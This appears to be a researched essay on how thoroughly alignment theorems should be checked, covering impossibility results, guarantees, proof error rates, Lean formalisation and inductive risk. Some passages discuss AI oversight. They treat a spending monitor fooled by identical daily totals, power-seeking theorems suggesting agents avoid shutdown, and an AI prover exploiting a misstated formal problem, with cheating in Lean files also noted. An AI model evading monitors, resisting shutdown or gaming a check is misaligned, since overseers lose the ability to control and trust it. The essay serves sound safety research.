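# How much checking an alignment theorem needs: impossibility results, guarantees and exploratory results

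## Three uses of a theorem in alignment and the ways each can fail

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Most of its evidence comes from experiments, but some comes from theorems about AI systems or about ways of training and supervising them.

A theorem starts from assumptions, which are statements the mathematician takes as given, such as "the agent controls only one bank account". A proof is a chain of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, in which each step follows from the earlier ones by logic alone. Real AI systems are too complicated to reason about this way, so the theorem describes a formal model, which is a simplified mathematical version of the system with a fixed list of things it can do and exact rules for what happens when it does them.

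People rely on alignment theorems because a theorem covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a system may well want that coverage. So may a funder with ten proposals for variations on one idea, since a single theorem ruling out the idea would save the funder from paying for ten failures.

The reviewer may be reading a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument relies mainly on theory about the training method rather than on test results. They think nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, because some of the evidence it needs does not exist.

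### The payment gate

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its office supplies. A small program, the gate, sits between the agent and the company's bank. It keeps a running total of the day's payments and blocks any payment that would take the total above £100.

The company's safety reviewer wants a limit on what the agent can lose. The theorem for her is that if every payment passes through the gate, no more than £100 leaves the account in a day. The proof is short. The total is zero at the start of the day. Whenever it stands at t and the agent requests a payment p, the gate approves only if t + p ≤ 100. So the total after the payment is again at most 100, and the same step covers the next payment and the one after that. A theorem in this role is a *guarantee*: a system or training method has a desired property whenever stated assumptions hold. Its form is

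for every system S: if A(S), then P(S)

with A for the assumptions and P for the property. The reviewer gets P for her own system only if she can also establish A for it, and the proof is no help with that.

A funder has an application from a team that wants to catch fraudulent purchases with a monitor that receives only each day's total. The relevant theorem is that no such monitor can separate fraud from honest spending. On Monday the agent spends £60 on paper and £40 on toner. On Tuesday it spends £60 on paper and sends £40 to a fraudster. The monitor's input is 100 on both days, so it gives the same verdict on both and is wrong on one of them. A more sophisticated monitor has the same problem. A randomised monitor that raises the alarm on 90% of days like Tuesday also raises it on 90% of days like Monday. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies this pattern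 as "indistinguishability", meaning that different causes produce the same observation and more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

This is an *impossibility result*, or no-go theorem: no method in a stated class can achieve a stated goal under stated assumptions. In symbols,

if A, then for every method M in class C: not G(M)

where G(M) means that M achieves the goal. Put differently, the assumptions, the class and the goal contradict one another. The philosopher Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, stresses how little this settles, because a contradiction does not show which of its ingredients to give up. The monitoring team could drop the goal of perfect separation and settle for doing better than chance, which may be feasible if days with fraud tend to have higher totals. It could leave the class, and give the monitor the names of the payees. Or it could look for a company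 where the assumption fails, say one whose honest spending comes to exactly £37 every day, with any fraud on top. Each of these is a *way round*, a change of assumption, class or goal that takes an approach outside the theorem.

The third use belongs to a researcher who wonders whether agents like this one would tend to hoard money. She draws a model with two steps. At step one the agent either spends its £100, which leads to outcome a, or keeps it. If it keeps the money, it chooses at step two between outcomes b and c. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent heads for the highest. Take any three different numbers. There are six ways to hand them out among a, b and c. In two of the six the highest number lands on a, and spending is optimal. In the other four, keeping the money is. So in this model most reward functions favour keeping money. The result is *exploratory*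 if its job is to suggest that a research direction is worth pursuing, and the argument then runs as follows:

P holds in the model T; real systems resemble T in some respects; so it is worth finding out whether something like P holds for them

Only the first clause is a theorem. The rest is judgement.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved serious versions of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on the state. Suppose the options open after one action (the richer one) include a copy of the options open after another (the poorer one). If a reward function makes the poorer action strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a reward function that makes the richer action strictly better. Under some further conditions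 on the model, it follows that the poorer action can't be strictly better for more than half of the rearrangements of a set of rewards. Shutdown is a state with no further options, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid it. "Most" here counts all rearrangements equally, though Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice.

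### Four places for an error

A theorem's proof, formal statement or assumptions can contain an error, as can the conclusion someone draws from it, and someone who checks only one of these will generally miss an error in another.

The proof can be wrong. Suppose the formal model of the gate allows two requests to arrive at the same moment. The total stands at £40, the agent makes two requests for £60 each, and the gate compares both with £40 before recording either. It approves both, and the total reaches £160. The proof above took payments one at a time, so it missed this case, and the theorem is false. (If the model rules out simultaneous requests, the proof is valid and the problem is in the assumptions.) A *proof check*, which establishes whether the stated conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, should find this kind of error, although such errors do get published.

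Suppose the proof is correct, but "day" in the formal statement means a calendar day. The agent spends £100 at 23:59 and another £100 at 00:01. The theorem allows this, but a reader who took "£100 a day" to cover any 24 hours would be wrong by a factor of two. Similarly, if the gate subtracts refunds from the running total, the theorem limits only the net outflow, so the agent can pay out £100, collect a refund of £100 and pay £100 to somebody else. A *statement check* compares the formal statement with what its readers take it to mean. One contributor to the forum thread *why theorems a brief defence* thinks that formulating the right theorem for alignment is probably harder than proving it. That is a guess, but even the gate's theorem, which has a one-sentence statement and a three-line proof, contains two ambiguous words in its statement.

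A published example is Yampolskiy's theorem that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain in their survey that the proof deals only with "explicit control", in which the system takes every order literally, and that it relies on self-referential paradoxes. The same proof shows that nobody can control another human being, or even themselves, in this sense. Since people supervise one another tolerably well, the theorem cannot be ruling out what most readers mean by control.

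The gate's assumptions can also fail for a mundane reason, such as the agent having the login for a company credit card. The proof is still sound and the statement still clear, but the assumption that every payment passes through the gate is false, so the theorem no longer applies. An *assumption audit* checks whether each assumption holds for the real system. Buhl and colleagues carry out a small one on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges the argument. An older theorem shows that debaters with unlimited computing power, playing optimally, can settle any question in a very large class of problems before a judge with limited time. Buhl and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited debaters unrealistic and ask for a different proof, in which one debater needs only modestly more computation than the other (by a polynomial factor).

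Finally, people can conclude more than a theorem proves. The reviewer's theorem limits only one day's payments from one account, yet she writes in her report that the agent "cannot do serious financial harm". At £100 a day, the agent can spend £36,500 a year, and it can sign a ten-year lease without paying anything that day. The funder can overreach too, by concluding that monitoring an agent's spending is pointless when the theorem covers only monitors that receive daily totals.

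Physicists argued for decades over a possible mistake of this kind. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no "hidden variables", unseen quantities underneath the known theory, could complete quantum mechanics. Dardashti recounts what followed. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of the proof's formal assumptions was equivalent to the thesis itself. In 1963 two physicists who did not know of her objection described the proof as "rather decisive". In 1966 John Bell showed that the formal proof did not justify the informal conclusion, and in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim. Most of this dispute concerns an assumption and a conclusion, so rechecking the steps between them would not have ended it.

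### What a false assumption costs

If an assumption of a guarantee or an impossibility result turns out to be false, the conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true. For example, an agent with a spare credit card might never use it, and a monitor that receives the payees' names might still miss every fraud.

The cases differ in the decision somebody has already made. The reviewer let the agent run, so the false assumption is a hazard until somebody notices it, and that may well be the agent. For the funder, who turned an application down, the false assumption is an opportunity because it marks a place to look for a method that works. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online reference work for mathematics and physics, makes the general point that these theorems often serve to bring out loopholes because they depend on assumptions. In 1981, for instance, Nielsen and Ninomiya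 proved that physicists could not simulate neutrinos on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for space and time. As Dardashti notes, others later got round the theorem by giving the lattice an extra dimension.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Provable security and foundations of mathematics* argues that neither physicists' no-go theorems nor mathematical theories of security are absolute, because both hold only if the world meets their conditions, and it often does not. The logic is right, but the argument doesn't distinguish the failure of a no-go theorem from the failure of a security theory, and the two have very different consequences.

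An impossibility result with a false assumption can still do harm. The opportunity it overlooks is useful only if someone looks for it, and a funder who has closed the programme has nobody looking. People tend to discover a bad guarantee when it causes a loss, but a bad impossibility result can go unchallenged for thirty years, as von Neumann's more or less did. How much checking either one deserves depends on how much is at stake.

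Errors in the model do less damage to exploratory results. Suppose the researcher modelled the situation badly, and spending the money also leaves the agent a choice between two outcomes. Each action now leaves two outcomes open. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, 12 favour each action, so there is no longer a majority for keeping the money. Her result was false of the situation she had in mind, but she has still learned that it depended entirely on the number of outcomes each action left open and not on money.

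The power-seeking theorems have a similar history. The original results concern agents that act optimally and observe everything, and real trained systems may do neither. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later studied decision-makers ranging from optimal to random. Turner now says on his website, turntrout, that the optimal-policy setting is a misleading frame for alignment and that he prefers the later paper. That admission would be alarming if people were already relying on the theorems as a guarantee, but it is roughly what should happen with exploratory results.

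### Finding the use by removing the theorem

All of this depends on knowing which of the three uses a document makes of its theorem. Readers can't tell from the mathematics, but they can find out by removing the theorem from the argument and seeing which decision changes.

A theorem's use depends on which decision would change without it. Without the £100 theorem, the reviewer would want a human signature on every purchase before she let the agent run, so that theorem is a guarantee. Without the theorem about daily totals, the funder would pay for the monitor, so that one is an impossibility result. Without the two-step model, a researcher would spend her spring on another project but nobody's money would be less safe, so the model is exploratory. If no decision would change, the theorem is decoration, and the checking budget can be spent elsewhere.

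The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process, far too impractical to run, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The proof serves as a guarantee, because without it the claim that a well-trained system makes few mistakes loses its support, and the argument for deployment fails. That argument also needs evidence that the human judges are reliable and that training reached the point the proof describes. The older theorem about unlimited debaters is exploratory in this safety case, because no claim about this particular system depends on it, though it gives readers more reason to take an interest in debate.

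The same theorem can also have different uses in different documents. Suppose the company publishes its daily totals but wants to hide from competitors whom it buys from. Its privacy officer can cite the theorem that showed the monitor could not work: given two days with the same total, nobody who receives only totals can tell which supplier was paid. In her document the theorem is a guarantee. If a competitor obtains the list of payees, the assumption that it receives only totals fails and the buying information leaks. A list of payees gave the monitoring team a way around the impossibility result.

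Something like this has happened to the power-seeking theorems. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they hope to encourage rigorous discussion of the possibility. That is an exploratory use, although they also suggest, based on the theorems, that designers might be unable to switch off a misbehaving agent. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks how the leading theorems, including theirs, bear on the likelihood that AI will soon pose an existential risk, and he argues that they face five challenges. When a theorem supports an argument about likelihood, removing it changes a probability and any budget or policy based on that probability. The footnote about how to count "most" did little harm while the theorem was only a reason for further research, but in a risk estimate it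 is among the first things to check, because the risk depends on which reward functions developers actually produce.

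## What goes wrong in published proofs and which checks find it

Nobody seems to have counted how often the proofs of alignment theorems are wrong, either in refereed papers or in forum posts. The existing counts come from algebra, cryptography and machine learning. They range from under 1% of papers to nearly all of them, largely because the people counting define errors differently.

### How often published proofs are wrong

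George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, used to review published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. According to *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022), he was one of the few reviewers there who read papers carefully. Lamport judged that exactly a third of Bergman's reviews, 28 of 84, reported a serious error, meaning an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the paper's author believed to be correct. The proportion was the same in the first 51 reviews, 17 of which reported such an error.

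The 84 papers are not a random sample, since all of them are in Bergman's own area, ring theory, and somebody chose which papers he got. If they were random, a count of 28 would put the true rate between 24% and 44%, with 95% confidence. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from the agreement. But he also says that he found one review borderline the second time and counted it as "no error" so that the totals would match. The cryptographer Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, complains that Lamport did not publish the list of errors, so anyone who wants to spot-check the errors has to redo the whole exercise.

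A theorem can be true even if its published proof is flawed. Lamport said in several talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, but in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) he apologised and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. Only 11 of the 84 reviews (13%) reported an incorrect result. Another 17 reported an error in the argument, but the result may well have been true. Errors also spread between papers, and two of the first eight incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had already found mistakes.

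Published corrections suggest a far lower rate. In almost every area of mathematics, well under 1% of papers had an erratum, according to a 2013 survey that Bernstein cites. This could be because proofs are nearly always right or because almost nobody reports the errors. Bernstein thinks the evidence so far can't rule out a true error rate below 1% or one above 50%. To settle the matter, he plans to draw 100 random papers from 2024 about attacks on cryptographic systems and produce, for each one, either a computer-checked proof or a counterexample to something the paper claims to have proved. He had finished one paper when he published the plan, so it has not yet produced an error rate.

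That first paper gave a formula for the average running time of a search algorithm. Bernstein found an input on which the algorithm never stops, which makes the average infinite. In the smallest version of his example, the algorithm has to find a two-bit string that begins with 1 and contains at most one 1. The only answer is 10, but the permitted settings restrict the search to strings with a 1 in second place, so it never ends. He found and checked the example in less than a day. The algorithm may still behave as predicted on virtually all inputs, so the example does not show that it is useless, and several older papers on the same method present their estimates as heuristics rather than theorems. Bernstein still counts the paper as an error because he intends to count every false claim in a proof, however easy it is to repair. His method should therefore give a higher error rate than Lamport's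 would for the same papers.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to check tens of thousands of mathematics papers. It reported errors in 9.6% of those in numerical analysis (2,271 of 23,761). For geometric topology, the abstract Rivin first posted gives 6.5% (862 of 13,209), but the table in a version dated ten days later gives 3.6% (16 of 446). The rate for category theory went from 0% of 93 papers to 6.1% of 3,720, but in the later version's discussion Rivin still tries to explain why the field has no errors.

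A more serious problem is that Rivin gives no rate of false alarms, so the 9.6% is compatible with very different true error rates. If the system catches 30% of flawed papers and never flags a sound one, the true rate is 32%, close to Lamport's third. If it catches 60% and wrongly flags 9% of the sound ones, the true rate is about 1.2%. There are also reasons to suspect false alarms. The system writes its own proof and compares it with the paper's, and for four of the seven papers by Euler on the list of errors, the verdict is "both wrong". One of the printed explanations is also mistaken. It describes the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on as having "unbounded gaps", but the gaps alternate between 1 and 2.

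*To Err Is Human* (2025) comes closest to counting errors in research near alignment. It used a language model to check 2,500 papers from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The model reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, so the presence of an error is not a useful test of whether to trust a paper. The share with at least one potentially substantive mistake was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% in TMLR. These figures cover all kinds of mistakes, though mathematical ones are the most common. They are close to Lamport's figure of one third, but this is probably a coincidence.

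Bergman's numbers are a reasonable starting guess for an ordinary refereed paper that no specialist has read closely. They put the chance of a serious flaw at about one in three and the chance of a false result at about one in eight, but either number could be off by more than a factor of two.

### What happens to the theorem when the proof fails

An error in a proof does not show whether the theorem is true. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists cases with very different outcomes. Semyon Alesker published a theorem in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2007, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true". A 1970 argument by Baker about the geometry of certain functions, which later authors had reused, could not be repaired because Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed in 2018 that its conclusion was wrong.

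A case from October 2026 turned out better. The company Axiom Math was formalising part of the published proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. *Formalisation* means writing a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a small program can check every step. Bernstein's entry for 28 October records counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification. On its own, that line could be misread to mean that the classification had collapsed.

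In Axiom Math's less alarming account, its engineers were formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification, when they found counterexamples to an assertion used in the argument. The company says that other proofs of the theorem remain valid and that the classification is unaffected. It then developed a different proof, drawing on work by Ronald Solomon from 1976, and formalised the version for simple groups in Lean. Proofs that use only the theorem itself don't need to be rechecked, but any other proof that uses the false assertion does.

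If this theorem had been the only support for a safety case, the reviewer would have had to stop relying on it as soon as the counterexamples appeared, even though it was true. She could have relied on it again once she had read one of the other proofs.

### How long errors survive in cryptography

Cryptographers use theorems as guarantees more than almost anyone else. A "proof of security" usually shows that anyone who could break a new scheme could, with similar effort, break a simpler component that people already trust. Banks and manufacturers then adopt the scheme partly because of the proof, so one might expect people to read the proof carefully.

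An error in the security proof for OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting any tampering with them, took fourteen years to find. Phillip Rogaway published the proof in 2004, and OCB2 became an international (ISO) standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out the error and presented practical attacks on OCB2.

XCB, which encrypts disks using the standard cipher AES, lasted longer. Bernstein tells its history in his 2025 paper. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a refereed proof in 2007 that anyone who broke XCB could break AES, and XCB became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper reported a flaw in the proof that allowed a fast attack when the disk's blocks had unusual lengths, and gave a new proof of security for normal lengths. In autumn 2024 two teams independently published fast attacks for normal lengths as well, and one of them identified a fatal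 flaw in both refereed proofs. McGrew and Fluhrer agreed. So the error went undetected for seventeen years, through a standards process and an inspection by specialists who knew that the first proof was faulty.

The 1994 proof for the padding scheme OAEP was flawed, but it went essentially unexamined for seven years, even though MasterCard and Visa had included the scheme in a payment standard. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes pointed out that this proof was short and well written, and wondered whether anyone reads the long, badly written ones at all.

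These cases all come from lists of failures, so we can't use them to estimate how common failures are, but they show that years of use are weak evidence that a proof is correct. A safety-case reviewer who hears that a theorem "has stood since 2019" should ask who tried to break it, and might find that nobody did. Alignment guarantees may also be harder to test than ciphers, where a successful attack produces a forged message that anyone can verify.

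### What each check catches, misses and costs

The easiest useful check is for a specialist to read the proof and ask about the step that looks wrong. In October 2021 a team posted a faster quantum algorithm for a problem that matters to new encryption systems. A week and a half later Bernstein wrote to ask how one of their corollaries followed from a theorem. He got no answer and posted his doubts publicly, and the team withdrew the paper the following September. Reading fails when the reader shares the author's assumptions or skips the familiar parts. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky claimed that hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it resembles arguments known to be correct.

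A numerical search tests a theorem without checking its proof. A computer generates many cases, and the searcher looks for one in which the assumptions hold but the conclusion doesn't. In *Some instructive mathematical errors*, Brent (2021) reviews mistakes by eminent mathematicians, other authors and himself, and considers how mathematical software such as Maple and Sage might have caught some of them earlier. A confirmed counterexample refutes a theorem, but even a thousand failed attempts to find one prove very little, because the bad cases may be rare or too large to try.

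An independent second proof of a theorem protects against an error in the first, as long as it does not rely on the same faulty step. Axiom Math's new proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem avoided the false assertion, but the second XCB proof had the same flaw as the first.

Formalisation is the strictest proof check, since the program accepts no gaps. It also turns up errors that nobody was looking for. Paulson (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, reports that one of his postdocs found a significant error this way in a quantum games paper with nearly a thousand citations. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to formalise a widely cited 2006 paper on the stability of a model with two pairs of Higgs bosons. Its authors had stated that a certain condition guaranteed stability, and he showed that it didn't. It was the first physics paper he had analysed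 in Lean, according to Фокус's *Наукові дослідження з фізики містять помилки* (2026). The authors accepted the finding and told him a correction would follow.

Formalisation used to take too long for most purposes. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimated that a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks, even when all the concepts already existed in the computer. For research papers, Scientific American gives a figure of months or even years. Bernstein formalised four of his own papers in only a few weeks each, but he didn't attempt two others because the background material alone would have taken months. AI has since reduced these times a great deal. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly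 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines a page. No one will read all of them, but someone who wants to use a single theorem only has to read its statement and the definitions behind it.

Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a proof for number 480 on a list of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Baez explains that the proof was trivial because the system had exploited a mistake in the formal version of the problem. Lean checked the proof correctly, but the proof was of the misstated version. Only a statement check, in which someone compares the formal statement with the original problem, finds this kind of error.

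| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Gaps, false intermediate claims, unclear definitions | Errors the reader shares with the author; long or familiar-looking passages | Days of a specialist's time |
| Numerical search | False theorems, and false intermediate claims if someone tests them separately | Rare or very large counterexamples; a bad proof of a true theorem | Hours to days, plus time to rule out rounding errors |
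| Independent re-proof | Faults peculiar to the first argument | Faults in any step or source that both arguments use | As much as new research |
| Formalisation in Lean | Every gap between the formal assumptions and the formal conclusion | A formal statement that means something else | Formerly weeks to years; now sometimes days, with AI |
| Statement check | Wrong definitions, swapped or extra conditions, trivial cases | Errors in the proof | Hours to days, by someone who knows what the theorem is for |

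The times in the table for reading, searching and checking statements are rough guesses. None of the five checks shows whether the assumptions hold for a real system, so that needs a separate assumption audit.

### The natural latents theorem, from 9 to 1771 and back

One theorem from alignment theory went through all five checks within about a year, and failed some of them.

A *latent* is a variable that helps to explain what someone observes. A *natural latent* accounts for everything the observations have in common, and you can work it out from any one of them. For example, suppose two newspapers print last night's football score, and each also has its own crossword. The score is a natural latent because you can learn it from either paper, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about one paper by reading the other. David Lorell and John Wentworth study natural latents as part of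 a wider programme on whether different minds form the same concepts.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so the theory measures how badly each one fails. Write X and Y for the two observations and V for the latent. There are three errors, in bits of information:

I(X;Y|V), what X still reveals about Y once V is known

I(V;X|Y), what X reveals about V that Y does not

I(V;Y|X), what Y reveals about V that X does not

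If all three are zero, V is an exact natural latent. A *stochastic* latent may contain randomness of its own; for example, a coin toss might decide whether it reports the score. A *deterministic* latent is a fixed function of X and Y. Lorell and Wentworth wanted to prove that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one does too. More precisely, they wanted to show that there is a constant C such that, for every X and Y with finitely many values and every stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times as large.

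For example, let X be a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. X and Y share 0.531 bits of information, and knowing Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X. Take the stochastic latent that reveals X half the time and is otherwise blank. Its first error is half of 0.531, its second is half of 0.469, and its third is zero, for a total of 0.5. The deterministic latent V = X has a lower total error, 0.469. C = 1 would therefore do here, but the theorem needs a single constant that works in every case.

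In 2025 Lorell and Wentworth believed they had a proof with C = 9. It relied on an intermediate theorem that limited how much one of the errors could grow when they replaced the latent with a modified version. To prove that theorem, they expanded the error as a Taylor series in δ = √P − √Q, where P and Q are two probabilities of the same outcome, and kept only the terms up to second order. They scaled P and Q down towards zero, so that δ also went to zero, and assumed that the dropped terms no longer mattered.

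Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. The third-power term depends on δ divided by √P, and scaling shrinks both at the same rate. If P = 4z and Q = 9z, for example, then √P = 2√z and δ = √Q − √P = √z, so the ratio stays at 1/2 however small z becomes, and the approximation never improves. Lorell and Wentworth first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which does go to zero. But that factor shrinks the terms they kept as much as the ones they dropped. They soon agreed, and put the chance that this was a fundamental flaw in a large part of their theory above 80%.

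Gillen and Harwood also had counterexamples to the intermediate theorem. The first exceeded a factor of 10, and later ones made the factor grow without limit, so no other constant would have made the theorem true. Lorell and Wentworth had seen similar numbers and attributed them to numerical error, as Gillen and Harwood did at first. Gillen and Harwood both felt confident of every step in the proof, and one of them was so sure the error was numerical that he spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. They switched to software that does exact algebra, though it sometimes lost precision without warning, and the counterexample was still there. The numerical search had found the error early, but the people using it dismissed the result because they trusted the proof.

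They had not disproved the theorem they actually wanted. After searching for counterexamples for a week, one of the pair reported that the best deterministic latent had always been within a factor of 2 of the stochastic one, and he expected that somebody could rescue the theorem.

Lorell did so in 2026 with a constant of 1771, after about a month of working with AI models that wrote definitions and proofs in Lean. He declined to write the proof out in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers. Others, mostly with AI help, lowered the constant to 698, 517 and 96, and then below 7, each time with a proof in Lean. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.838, but a contributor later constructed a distribution that needs a constant above 2, using exact fractions and strict error bounds rather than Lean. If that calculation is right, the true constant is between 2 and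 7, and the earlier searches missed the worst cases.

It matters that the theorem adds the errors together. One contributor would have preferred a version in which the deterministic latent must match the stochastic one on the first error and may do worse only on the other two. An AI model supplied a counterexample, which the noisy coin can illustrate. Suppose the stochastic latent reveals X only 1% of the time. Its first error is slightly below 0.531, which rules out a deterministic latent that is always blank. For every other deterministic latent, the other two errors total at least 0.469 bits, against 0.00469 for the stochastic one. This ratio of 100 can be made as large as you like by revealing X less often. The contributor agreed that this version is false. The two statements look similar, and a reader who remembered the theorem as "deterministic latents are nearly as good" might easily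 use the wrong one.

### What the Lean proof left to people

Readers can believe the 1771 proof without following it, but they need to know that Lean checked the complete proof and that it proves the right statement.

Lean can help with the missing parts. An author may leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or may add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A careless or dishonest author could even add the theorem itself as an axiom. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. For *odd-order* (2026), a Lean proof of a famous theorem about finite groups, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry". The 698 version of the natural latents theorem passed the same test. The AI model that ran the test also found that the main theorems that others would import from the project still had 1771 in them, so the headline and the formal statement were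 different, though both were true.

The best evidence that the formal statement was correct came from a researcher who had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell announced his result. This researcher wrote a short piece of code to connect the two versions, which gave a proof of the handwritten one. After that, nobody had to trust the AI's own definitions, because any discrepancy would have stopped the connection from working. The researcher also ran the files through comparator, a tool that resists deliberate cheating better than Lean's ordinary check. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems also uses comparator on solutions, and new problems are carefully reviewed before they are added.

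Even a deliberate check of the statement can fail. Another contributor extended the theorem from two observations to any number and proved it in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6. He had checked the statement and definitions and was happy with them. Then, while answering an unrelated question, he noticed that he had proved a bound for *weak* natural latents when he meant *strong* ones. A weak latent can be recovered after losing any one observation, while a strong one can be recovered from any single observation. With ten newspapers, any nine must reveal the score in the weak version, and any one must reveal it in the strong version. With two newspapers the versions are the same, since losing one leaves one, so nobody could tell from the original theorem which was meant. He has since proved bounds for both versions and all those in between.

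The program that checks Lean proofs could also have bugs, but this is a smaller worry because the program is short and people can run a second one written independently. A public benchmark of such checkers went live in 2026, according to Lean's timeline. Lean files are themselves programs that can affect the machine they run on, so reviewers should run other people's files on an isolated machine.

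AI systems now do much of the remaining checking. One reader asked models from two companies to look for cheating in Lorell's files and to compare the formal theorem with the intended one, and they found nothing wrong. Another reader replied that a model reading AI-written text might fall into the same way of thinking as the model that wrote it. Nobody has tested that for these proofs. But Rivin's system compared its own proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers with a published version and concluded that both made a critical error at the same point. The XCB proofs show that human specialists can share a blind spot too.

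If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, 16% get past both, so the second check adds little. A second model with the same prompt may well share that many of the first one's misses, but a different kind of check is less likely to. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026). He asked two AI models to write up some background theory together, then passed the document to a company that formalises mathematics. Within a day or so, the company's tool had found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims.

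Something similar happened with natural latents before Lorell's proof appeared. A researcher spent about two weeks prompting one of Anthropic's models to prove the theorem, and it produced a purported proof with a large constant. When asked to formalise the proof, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and always seemed a couple of sessions from finishing. The researcher gave up after a week of formalising, unsure how much of the proof had ever been valid.

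## Working out how much checking a decision needs

When a reviewer has found no error in a proof, whether she has checked it enough depends on what would happen if she had missed one.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) contains the best-known argument about it. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their science.

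Theorems are no exception. A correct proof leaves no room for doubt, but whether a particular proof is correct is an ordinary hypothesis, and roughly a third of the published proofs that Bergman reviewed had a serious flaw.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people weigh the consequences. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet to a pet monkey. The evidence that the batch is free of active virus could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis suits both. Applying the child's standard to both would be too strict for the monkey.

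The theorem about daily payment totals also has two users. The funder relied on it to turn down a monitor, and the privacy officer relied on it to keep the company's suppliers secret. A mathematician who checks the proof can't decide what is good enough for both of them. If Jeffrey is right, she should tell both that there is, say, a 5% chance of an error, and let each decide whether that risk is acceptable.

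Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which takes another value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept such hypotheses either, though he admitted that the objection was weighty and that the difficulties with his view might be fatal. Rudner seems right at least about effort, since whether the 5% comes from a quick guess or a month of reading should depend on what is at stake.

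*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) defends Rudner's conclusion on more practical grounds. Scientists choose methods, decide which data are sound and interpret them long before they announce a result. Any of these choices can be wrong, and the people who act on the result never see them. Someone checking a theorem makes similar choices, such as whether to work through a routine-looking lemma or whether "day" means a calendar day. A funder who hears only "5%" doesn't know what those choices were. So Jeffrey has the better account of what the mathematician should report, but Douglas is right that the mathematician needs to know what the theorem is for before checking it.

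Douglas also describes a trade-off in tests of whether a chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals. A looser standard of statistical significance gives more false alarms and misses fewer real effects, and a stricter one does the reverse. To reduce both errors, scientists need a better experiment, such as one with more animals. For a theorem, the equivalent is more checking, which costs money.

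### The chance that the argument is unsound

If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and use the formula

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound the catastrophe also has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

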